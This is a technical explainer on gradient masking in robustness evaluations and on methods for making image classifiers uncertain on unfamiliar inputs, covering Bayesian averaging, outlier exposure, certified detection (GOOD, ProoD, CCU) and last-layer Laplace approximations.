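Like ODIN's step, a search that uses only the gradient's sign works until rounding makes the gradient zero, as happens in the second network with 32-bit arithmetic. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this problem in two networks trained on voting data, which often gave outputs of exactly [1, 0] or [0, 1] and zero gradients after training. The paper attributes this to the limits of floating-point numbers and overcomes it with a modified loss.

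A defence's design can also cause masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes defences that lead to missing or incorrect derivatives, random gradients, or gradients that vanish or explode over a very long chain of computations. Softmax saturation fits best under incorrect derivatives, which the paper defines to include those caused by numerical instability. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

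### The argument for Bayesian averaging

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argue that vanishing gradients can be a real protection. Their theorem is about the loss gradient averaged over the posterior of a Bayesian network. It assumes that:

- the networks are extremely wide, the training data are unlimited, and training has brought the loss to zero on all familiar inputs
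- the familiar inputs form a smooth surface within the input space
- the average uses the exact posterior, with a prior that hardly favors any weights over others

Under these assumptions, the averaged gradient is zero at almost every familiar input. The argument has three steps:

1. The loss is zero everywhere on the surface, so moving along the surface can't raise it. Only directions that leave the surface can.
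2. The data don't determine how a network behaves in those directions. For any network with gradient v there, another network makes the same predictions on the surface and has gradient −v.
3. Both networks fit the data equally well, so they get the same posterior weight and their gradients cancel.

The third step has a gap, because the existence of an opposite for every network doesn't show that the two kinds are equally common in the posterior. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the earlier result as a conjecture. It proves the conjecture for infinitely wide networks with Gaussian priors if the data lie on a flat subspace, such as a plane through the origin.

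When the training data lie on a plane, reflecting the input space in that plane changes neither the data nor the prior. The average output must therefore be the same at mirrored points on either side, so its slope across the plane must be zero. Natural images don't lie on a plane, but Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because nearby training points often have the most influence on a prediction.

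The vanishing loss gradient also has a simpler explanation that doesn't require averaging over networks. A differentiable loss that is never negative is at its minimum wherever it equals zero, so its gradient there is zero. With the usual classification loss, zero loss means p = 1, and the factor 1 − p makes each network's gradient zero. Bortolussi and colleagues state that a single network's loss gradient is generally nonzero in this situation, which can't be right for such a loss. The cancellation argument is needed only for the gradient of the output, which their 2022 theorems address.

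### Cancellation between models and saturation within one

Cancellation can change what the averaged network predicts, whereas saturation only hides a boundary. Let d be the distance moved in some direction away from a familiar image, and compare three cases:

| Models and their lead for the correct class | Loss gradient of each model at d = 0 | Average gradient | Where the averaged prediction changes |
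|---|---|---|---|
| One model: 200 − 1,000d | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | d = 0.2 |
| Two models: 2 + 10d and 2 − 10d | −1.2 and +1.2 | 0 | Never |
| Two models: 5 + 10d − 500d² and 5 − 10d − 500d² | −0.07 and +0.07 | 0 | d = ±0.1 |

In the second case, each model alone changes its prediction at a distance of 0.2, but the average of their probabilities is always highest for the correct class, so averaging does protect the prediction in that direction. In the third case, the gradients cancel just as well, but the decision boundary is only 0.1 away. The theorems apply to the gradient at points on the surface, but adversarial examples usually lie off it.

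If the gradients of the individual models are large and point in different directions, they are cancelling, but if each is close to zero, the models are saturated.

Carbone and colleagues found clearly nonzero gradients in individual networks and much smaller ones after averaging over up to 100 networks. But averaging 100 independent gradients with no common direction shrinks them about tenfold anyway. A small common component could remain, and its sign might be enough for a successful attack, as Carbone and colleagues point out.

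### The experiments and their re-examination

Carbone and colleagues tested Bayesian networks on 500 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), changing each pixel value by at most 0.1. They approximated the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or more cheaply with Bayes by Backprop. The percentages are the images still classified correctly:

| Data and method | Random noise | Single-step gradient attack | Iterative gradient attack |
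|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than either attack. Carbone and colleagues take this as confirmation that the gradients vanish. The result also shows that the attacks missed errors within the permitted distance, so the last two columns overstate the networks' robustness.

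In the extended paper, accuracy under an iterative attack on MNIST, again limited to 0.1, was 86.4% for Bayesian networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% for those trained with Bayes by Backprop and 33.4% for ordinary networks. The Bayesian networks also did better against an attack that estimates the gradient from differences between outputs. This check is weaker than it seems, because saturation can defeat that attack too when the outputs round to exactly 1 and their difference is zero.

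Feng and colleagues inspected the published code and found three problems:

- The logits were very large, which made the gradient exactly zero for a large fraction of the images.
- The code applied the softmax twice. Standard attack software expects logits, but a Bayesian network outputs averaged probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, which distorts the loss and weakens the attack.
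- The attack followed the average of the networks' loss gradients, not the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. If three networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.000001, the average loss is a high 4.7, although the averaged prediction of 0.6 is still correct. An attack on the average loss can therefore waste effort on a network that is already wrong.

After fixing these problems, they got very different accuracies on MNIST:

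| Method | Attack | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Single-step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Iterative | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Bayes by Backprop | Single-step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Bayes by Backprop | Iterative | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The re-evaluation used stronger attacks than the original, allowing changes of up to 0.3 instead of 0.1 and running the iterative attack for 40 steps instead of 15, so the coding errors don't account for the whole drop. Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks and tried smaller changes. Their results varied considerably with the random seed and training settings, but Bayesian networks had no marked advantage over ordinary ones. At 0.3, accuracy under the iterative attack was 0.6% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 1.1% with ordinary training. Their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks had only about 100,000 weights,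 so larger ones remain untested.

Feng and colleagues accept the theory and dispute only the experiments. There doesn't seem to be a direct reply, although Bortolussi and colleagues published their extended paper in a journal in 2025, a year after the re-examination came out. For now, there is strong evidence that the tested networks aren't robust, but no good evidence that practical Bayesian networks come close enough to the theoretical limit to benefit from it.

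The re-examination also undermines Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs results in the previous section. Their code applied the softmax twice and left batch normalisation in training mode, so the detector may have used statistics of each batch. It also clipped the noisy comparison images to values between 0 and 1, although the pixel scale runs to 255. This made the noisy images nearly identical and their mutual information very low, which made the detector look better than it was. With the errors fixed, Feng and colleagues found that detection was no better than random and that mutual information had no advantage over entropy.

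Uncertainty scores for unfamiliar images were just as fragile. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy as the network rejected more and more of its most uncertain inputs. Perfect rejection scores 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible rejection 12.5%. A dropout network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 77.5% with unaltered SVHN images as the unfamiliar inputs. Slightly altering the SVHN images to lower the network's uncertainty reduced the score to 15.3%, because the network then rejected mostly familiar images.

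### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
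- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

The 2020 experiments on Bayesian networks show two of these signs. Random noise was more effective than the gradient attacks in three rows of the table, and the single-step attack was more effective than the iterative one in three. In two of the single-step cases the difference is five images or fewer, but the third, Bayes by Backprop on Fashion-MNIST (83.4% against 91.6%), is hard to dismiss.

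A network that shows none of the five signs isn't necessarily robust. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) present a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They object to a trend of treating the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that rely on randomness. Masking also varies in strength, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes several ways to measure it that take little compute.

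Checking whether an attack succeeds more often when larger changes are permitted can fail to reveal saturation. Many attacks start from a random point within the permitted distance. In the earlier example with k = 1,000, a large enough limit lets some random starts land beyond the boundary, so the success rate rises. The gradient at the original input is still zero, and a test with a smaller limit still overstates the robustness.

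### What a sound evaluation reports

The recommendations by Feng and colleagues are for Bayesian networks, but most of them apply more widely. A reader of a robustness claim should be able to find:

- accuracy on clean images and for a range of change sizes, up to a size at which the network fails
- the size of the gradients throughout the test, including how many are exactly zero
- confirmation that the test targets the averaged prediction, applies the softmax once, keeps normalisation layers fixed and leaves dropout on if the deployed model uses it
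- results from a standard suite such as AutoAttack if simpler attacks fail
- results from an attack designed for the whole system, including any detector

For averaged models, it would also help to report the gradients of the individual networks, since these separate cancellation from saturation.

Recent papers follow parts of this practice. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress an image before classifying it. It tests larger changes to the image, plots the loss around an image and replaces one defence's gradient with random noise. The attack worked about as well with the noise as with the real gradient, so the gradient carried little useful information and the apparent robustness was probably due to masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) reports that attacks transferred from other models had almost no effect on an object detector, while attacks with full access to the detector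 had a strong effect. Masking would produce the opposite pattern. The paper leaves testing with the complete AutoAttack suite to future work.

A plot of the loss surface can reveal problems with a robustness evaluation even when the results look good. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence's loss surface around images was extremely spiky. Switching off the defence's randomness made the surface much smoother, but left a significant local minimum where a search for adversarial examples could get stuck. This plot and another existing test would have given strong evidence that the original evaluation was unreliable.

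*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes work on gradient masking as "still evolving" and finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomised and multimodal models as well as AI agents. Mathematical guarantees of robustness avoid the problem of gradient masking because they don't depend on whether a search for adversarial examples succeeds, but Feng and colleagues note that they hold only for much smaller input changes than those in standard tests.

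## Training the network to be uncertain on outliers

An ordinary training set has no outliers, meaning inputs that belong to none of the classes, so the training loss doesn't penalise confidence on them. The simplest remedy is to add outliers to the training set and train the network to give every class the same probability on them. The architecture stays the same, and the detection score is still the maximum softmax probability. This often works well for images, but networks trained this way usually still become fully confident far from the data.

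### Noise images and their neighbours

Hein and colleagues proposed two versions of this idea, both of which use noise as outliers. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_c \log p_c(z)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual training loss, and z is a noise image. With ten classes, the second term is 0 when the network is certain and reaches its minimum, log 0.1 or about −2.3, when its prediction is uniform. They set λ to 1, so half of every batch is noise.

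Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels randomly shuffled, and the other half are uniform random noise. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation between 1 and 2.5 then smooths the noise, and rescaling stretches the values to the full range from 0 to 1.

Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) replaces each noise image with the most confidently classified image that a search can find near it:

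$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\;\max_c \log p_c(u)\Big]$$

Each value may change by up to 0.3. The search takes 40 gradient steps of 0.0075, just enough to reach that limit. A change of 0.3 would be easy to see in a photograph, but the inputs here are noise and still look like noise afterward.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

| Images to detect | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
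|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| ImageNet without similar classes | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 |

Adversarial noise is made by taking a noise image and searching for 200 steps, within a distance of 0.3, for an image that gets high confidence. CEDA lowered the average confidence on noise to 10%, the lowest possible value, but the average on adversarial noise was still 98.5%. Only ACET also lowered the confidence in the area around the noise images.

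Neither method helped with the three sets of ordinary photographs. The gain on images of house numbers may be due to their large smooth areas, which resemble blurred noise more than most photographs do.

The results for adversarial examples are better than the AUROC of 0.512 suggests. With a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images, the ACET network flagged 41% of the adversarial examples, even though it was not trained on any. The plain network flagged almost none.

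The other datasets show how much depends on the task. Each cell gives the values for plain training, CEDA and ACET, in that order:

| Trained on | Test error (%) | AUROC, adversarial noise | AUROC, adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51 / 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.031 / 0.998 / 0.992 | 0.358 / 0.549 / 0.692 |
| SVHN | 3.53 / 3.50 / 3.52 | 0.004 / 0.062 / 1.000 | 0.004 / 0.009 / 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87 / 8.87 / 8.44 | 0.035 / 0.032 / 0.999 | 0.034 / 0.014 / 0.512 |
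| CIFAR-100 | 31.97 / 32.74 / 32.24 | 0.000 / 0.015 / 0.998 | 0.010 / 0.012 / 0.267 |

On MNIST, CEDA was enough to handle adversarial noise. For a network trained on SVHN, ACET also helped with real photographs, raising the AUROC for classrooms from 0.945 to 0.997. Hein and colleagues see almost no difference between the test errors, which is fair for three of the datasets, but on MNIST the number of mistakes out of 10,000 images rose from 51 to 66 with ACET and 74 with CEDA.

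Some of the near-perfect results for adversarial noise may be due to gradient masking, since ACET trains the network to be flat around noise images. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, Hein and colleagues report that the search either reached 100% confidence or made no progress, as one would expect if some searches had no gradient to follow.

### Real photographs as outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use large collections of real images instead of noise. For networks trained on small images, the outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. The extra loss for an outlier z is its cross-entropy with the uniform distribution:

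$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log p_c(z)$$

The Outlier Exposure loss avoids a saturation problem in CEDA. Suppose the network assigns an outlier its highest probability, $p_k$, for class $k$. The derivative of CEDA's outlier term with respect to that class's logit is $1 - p_k$, whereas for Outlier Exposure it is $p_k - 1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and $p_k = 0.9999$, these are 0.0001 and 0.9, so CEDA barely corrects the network on the outliers where it is most overconfident. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) nevertheless describes the difference between the two losses as typically minor in practice. This may be because a network trained from scratch sees outliers before it becomes confident about them.

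Hendrycks and colleagues first trained each network normally, then fine-tuned it for a few epochs with the extra loss. The AUROCs, averaged over eight or nine sets of test outliers, were:

| Trained on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |

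Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 test error only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers lowered the error to 4.26% and gave better outlier detection than fine-tuning, but it takes longer.

The gains were smallest for outliers that closely resemble the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.754 to 0.757. For the scene classifier, it rose from 0.615 to 0.631 on scenes from 69 new categories.

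The main exception is a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, whose AUROC rose from 0.879 to 0.933. Noise had not improved it. But both CIFAR datasets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues note that the remaining images include other pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. They probably include pictures of CIFAR-100 classes too, so the network may have trained on the kinds of objects it later had to recognise as unfamiliar.

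The choice of outliers matters a lot. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to training images, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. This is consistent with the results for CEDA and ACET, which use blurred noise and mostly helped detect noise and house numbers. Variety mattered more than quantity. In one test with outliers from CIFAR-100, increasing the number of classes from 10 to 30 clearly improved detection, but using more than 50 made hardly any difference. A sample of 50,000 images from the large collection worked almost as well as the whole collection.

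Outlier Exposure also works for text. With sentences from Wikipedia as outliers, the average AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.977 for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 0.821 to 0.993 for a classifier of questions.

### Why distant inputs still get high confidence

Theorem 3.1 still applies after outlier training if the network's weights meet its mild condition. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test with ACET networks. The median factor at which noise images reached 99.9% confidence was 49.8 for ACET networks and 28.1 for plain networks on SVHN, 45.3 and 8.1 on CIFAR-10, and 9.9 for both on CIFAR-100.

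The MNIST network is an extreme case, with a median scale factor of 3 × 10¹⁵. The required logit gap is roughly 9, so along a typical path the gap grows by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per unit of the scale factor, which makes the network practically constant far from the data.

The CIFAR-100 result is more typical of what outlier training does. The scaling factor didn't change, but after projection back into the box of valid images, none of the scaled images had a confidence above 95%, compared with 99.8% for the plain network. ACET corrected the predictions inside the box, where the training noise lies, but not those outside it. The correction can be incomplete even inside the box, as the SVHN network still gave half of the projected images more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 49.8, about 98% of an image's values are at the maximum, so these images look quite different from the training noise.

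For data without a fixed range, such as laboratory values, one could train on outliers that are much further away, but the network could still become confident beyond them. Suppose a two-class network learns to keep the logit gap between −0.1 and 0.1 at distances of 500 and 1,000 along some path, and both points are in the last linear region. The gap then changes by at most 0.0004 per unit of distance, but it can still reach 6.9, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence, at a distance of about 18,000.

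Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, tested several kinds of networks trained on CIFAR-10. They started from CIFAR-100 images and moved away in random directions, averaging the confidence over 100 paths. All but two of the networks became fully confident far from the starting images, including networks that had low confidence at those images. The two exceptions had certified guarantees for outliers.

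### Certified low confidence around outliers

A network trained to be uncertain on real outliers can be uncertain about a photograph but confident about a slightly altered copy. Testing for this is difficult because the gradient can be exactly zero around an outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that all the units in a layer may output zero around the outlier, so the logits don't change with the input. The softmax isn't the cause, since it responds strongly to changes in the logits when all classes are equally likely.

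The published results for ACET show how unreliable such tests can be. Bitterwolf and colleagues used ACET to train a CIFAR-10 network with photographs instead of noise. When an attacker could change each value of a CIFAR-100 image by up to 0.01 to raise the network's confidence, the AUROC was still 0.745. Meinke and colleagues later reported an AUROC of 0.040 for the same kind of test. The two tests used different networks, outliers and attacks, so the results aren't directly comparable. But Meinke and colleagues also report that training with ACET gives inconsistent results and sometimes almost no robustness.

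A certificate avoids the problem by calculating an upper limit on the confidence anywhere within a given radius. Both papers use interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every unit, layer by layer. In the toy network from earlier, suppose each feature of the input (1, 2) may change by up to 0.1:

1. The weighted sum of the first hidden unit, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
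2. The weighted sum of the second, $x_1 - x_2$, lies between −1.2 and −0.8, so this unit stays off.
3. The gap between the logits is $h_1 - 2h_2$, which therefore lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
4. The confidence can't exceed $1/(1 + e^{-2.2})$, or about 0.90.

The limits can be too pessimistic. At (3, 1), the method puts the gap between −1.6 and −0.4, but the true range is −1.4 to −0.6. The method treats the two hidden units as independent although both depend on the same features. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the limits are loose in deep networks unless training keeps them tight.

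Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), minimises such a limit for each training outlier. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The last of these is about two and a half brightness levels out of 255, which is hardly visible. The guaranteed AUROC in the next table uses the upper limit on each outlier's confidence, so no attack within the radius can push the AUROC any lower. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the outliers are CIFAR-100 images:

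| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD, limits on 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD, limits on all outliers | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

A guarantee of 0 means only that no useful limit is available. Applying the limits to every training outlier hurt ordinary detection, because some outliers show CIFAR-10 classes and the network had to become less confident about those classes too. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore prefer the 80% version, which applies the limits only to the easier outliers in each batch. Its guarantee of 0.423 is below chance, but that figure assumes an attack on every outlier.

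The guarantees were much stronger for SVHN, where the AUROC against CIFAR-100 images was at least 0.973 under any attack within the radius. Accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for plain training. On MNIST, GOOD had an AUROC of 0.990 for handwritten letters, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 0.033. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.7%.

The loss of accuracy looks small partly because every network in that comparison had the same fairly shallow design. In the later paper, a standard ResNet-18 classified 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.4% for a retrained GOOD network. On CIFAR-100, GOOD classified no more than 25% of images correctly.

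Meinke and colleagues avoid most of this cost by splitting the job between two networks. In their method, ProoD, an ordinary classifier predicts the class, and a small certified network estimates the probability q(x) that the input is familiar. The final prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{class}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{C}$$

Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, the confidence can't exceed $1/C + (1 - 1/C)\,q(x)$. With ten classes and a certified limit of 0.2 on q, for example, the confidence is at most 0.28. Only the small network needs a certificate, so the classifier can be as deep as necessary. The radius is 0.01 in all cases:

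| Trained on | Outliers | Accuracy, Outlier Exposure | Accuracy, ProoD | AUROC, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, ProoD | Guaranteed AUROC, ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.91% | 94.99% | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.91% | 94.99% | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.25% | 77.16% | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.197 |
| Nine types of animals from ImageNet | Flowers | 97.10% | 97.25% | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.575 |

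The guarantee barely reduces accuracy or ordinary detection performance, but it is weak, especially for CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues say that no current method, including theirs, can give a useful guarantee for the false positive rate at a fixed threshold. The certificates also cover only altered outliers, not adversarial examples made from familiar images.

The certificates make it possible to check how strong the attacks are. For ProoD, the AUROC under attack was never more than 1.4 points (on a scale of 100) above the guaranteed minimum, so a stronger attack could have lowered it by no more than that. Getting this close to the minimum took several gradient attacks with different starting points, to escape flat areas, and one attack that needs no gradient.

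ProoD also has a guarantee far from the data because of a small change to the certified network. That network computes q by applying a sigmoid to a single output, and all the weights into that output are negative. The ReLU features in its last hidden layer can't be negative, so if any of them grows without bound along a path, the output goes to minus infinity, q goes to zero, and the final prediction becomes uniform. Meinke and colleagues prove this for the case where the whole input is scaled up, but the same argument applies when a single feature grows.

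The guarantee fails in directions where no feature grows. Suppose the certified network has the toy network's two hidden units and the output $3 - h_1 - h_2$. Then q falls from 0.73 at (1, 2) to about 5 × 10⁻¹² at (10, 20). But in the quarter of the plane where both units are off, q is 0.95 at any distance, so a confident classifier would stay confident there. Meinke and colleagues searched a trained network for such directions, but q still went to zero in all 100 directions the search produced.

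GOOD was the other exception in their test of distant inputs. The units in its last hidden layer were all off in every distant region they examined, so its prediction stayed constant and uncertain. The method does not guarantee this in other directions.

### Outlier training in recent benchmarks

Early tests of outlier training were sometimes too easy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a shared benchmark for detectors, that their first version used some of the same classes for training outliers and test outliers, which turned detecting unknown classes into ordinary classification. The new version keeps the classes separate. It provides training outliers for the CIFAR datasets and for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but not for the full 1,000-class set.

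*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tests a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one of these outlier sets. Outlier Exposure improved detection for most sets of unfamiliar classes but not for MNIST digits, probably because digits look so different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A network that has learned to be uncertain about anything unusual may treat a degraded photograph of a dog as an outlier. The usual accuracy figures don't reveal this serious loss of accuracy because they come from test images very similar to the training images.

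Outlier Exposure is still used as a starting point for new methods, such as the one in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), and as a baseline. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) includes it in a comparison of detectors for plant diseases. Another method in that comparison adds an explicit class for outliers. The paper treats this method's performance as a rough upper bound because the method assumes that the outliers are known and labelled in advance.

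*BootOOD* (2025) trains on synthetic outliers instead of a fixed collection, and reports the best or nearly the best results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class ImageNet subset.

*RODEO* (2025) adapts its outliers to each training set, which makes the biggest difference for data unlike everyday photographs. On four sets of medical images, detection scores were between 62 and 72 (out of 100) with ImageNet photographs as outliers and between 76 and 89 with adapted ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two approaches scored almost the same. On MVTec-AD, a set of industrial inspection images, the ImageNet photographs worked slightly better, and an attack on the test images reduced the adapted version's score from 61.5 to 14.9.

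## Models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data

Outlier training leaves the architecture unchanged, so the network's confidence far from the data usually still climbs to 1. The alternative is to change the model to prevent this. Some methods explicitly measure the distance to the training data, while others make the spread of plausible predictions grow with the logits. Most of these models also have vanishing gradients far from the data, but their scores level off at values that indicate uncertainty.

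### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the training examples $x_l$:

$$f_c(x) = \sum_l a_{cl}\, e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|^2}$$

The weights $a_{cl}$ come from training, and γ determines how quickly an example's influence fades. Far from all examples, every term is close to zero, so all logits are nearly equal.

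Hein and colleagues quantify this in their Theorem 3.2. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest value of $\sum_l |a_{cl} - a_{jl}|$ over all pairs of classes. With C classes, every probability lies within ε of 1/C if

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1 + C\varepsilon)}$$

The result follows because no two logits can differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$, and the condition keeps this difference below $\log(1 + C\varepsilon)$. For ten classes with A = 100 and γ = 1, every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 once r exceeds 2.64. At twice that distance, the logits differ by at most 8 × 10⁻¹¹.

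The gradient therefore vanishes even faster than in a ReLU classifier, because the decay depends on the square of the distance. But the prediction is uniform far from the data, so the entropy is at its maximum and a simple threshold detects every distant input. Detection depends on the value at which the entropy levels off, which a vanishing gradient doesn't determine.

The theorem is less useful for photographs, because a new picture of a dog may have pixel values about as far from those of every training image as a meaningless picture does. The sum also has one term per training example, so predictions take a lot of computation. Hein and colleagues call finding a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

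### Adding a density model to a ReLU classifier

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, keep the ReLU classifier and add two density models. One, $p_{\text{in}}$, describes the training data, and the other, $p_{\text{out}}$, describes a large collection of outliers. Their method, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), mixes the classifier's prediction with a uniform one, as ProoD later did. In CCU, the classifier's share q comes from the two densities. With equal weight on both, it is

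$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) justify mixing in a uniform prediction. If the labels of unfamiliar inputs could be anything, a uniform prediction has the smallest worst-case error on those inputs, so the best overall prediction is a mixture of this kind.

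Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. Meinke and Hein chose this simple model because its behaviour far from the data is easy to control, whereas more powerful density models can assign high density to unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee requires every outlier Gaussian to be wider than every training-data Gaussian, and their training procedure keeps every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide.

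For example, with two input features, each density could be a single Gaussian, with the same centre but standard deviations of 1 and 2. Then q is 0.80 at the centre, 0.47 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 4. Even if the classifier is completely certain, the confidence of a ten-class prediction is at most 0.82, 0.52 and 0.11 at these distances. If the standard deviations were swapped, q would approach 1 far from the centre and the classifier's overconfidence would return.

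Unlike ProoD's guarantee, this one covers every direction, because an input that moves far from the data also moves away from all the Gaussian centres.

CCU also comes with an upper limit on the confidence in a whole region around an input. Meinke and Hein used this limit to design a test. Around each of 200 noise images, they found the largest region where CCU's confidence provably stays within 1.1 times the uniform level. They then searched that region for the image that made each detector most confident. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

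| Method | Test error | AUROC, attacked noise | AUROC, CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.6% | 0.000 | 0.873 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.7% | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Outlier Exposure | 4.7% | 0.000 | 0.953 |
| ACET, with photographs as outliers | 6.1% | 0.999 | 0.869 |
| CCU | 5.8% | 1.000 | 0.942 |

CCU was certain to pass this test, because its own certificate defines the regions. The test still shows how badly the other methods can fail on inputs that should be easy to reject. On ordinary photographs, CCU does no better than Outlier Exposure, which suggests that training on outliers accounts for most of CCU's improvement over the plain network. Both methods used 80 Million Tiny Images, so that dataset's overlap with CIFAR-100 classes is a concern here too.

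On CIFAR-100, CCU had a test error of 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for the plain network, although Meinke and Hein say that CCU loses no accuracy. The other methods trained on outliers also lost accuracy there, though somewhat less (24.7% test error for Outlier Exposure and 25.2% for ACET).

### A Gaussian distribution over the last layer

The method in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) takes less computation because it needs no density model or retraining. It replaces the trained last-layer weights w with a Gaussian distribution centred on w. The covariance Σ is the inverse of the curvature at w of the training loss, which includes a penalty on large weights. This Gaussian, called a Laplace approximation, is wide in the directions that the training data barely constrain.

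For two classes and a feature vector h, the logit then has a mean of $m = w^\top h$ and a variance of $v = h^\top \Sigma h$. Averaging the prediction over this distribution gives approximately

$$\text{confidence} \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. Far from the data, the features of a ReLU network grow linearly with distance d, so m grows like d and v grows like d². The fraction approaches a constant. With m = 2d and v = 4d², the constant is 1.60 and the confidence approaches 0.83, whereas the original network's confidence approaches 1.

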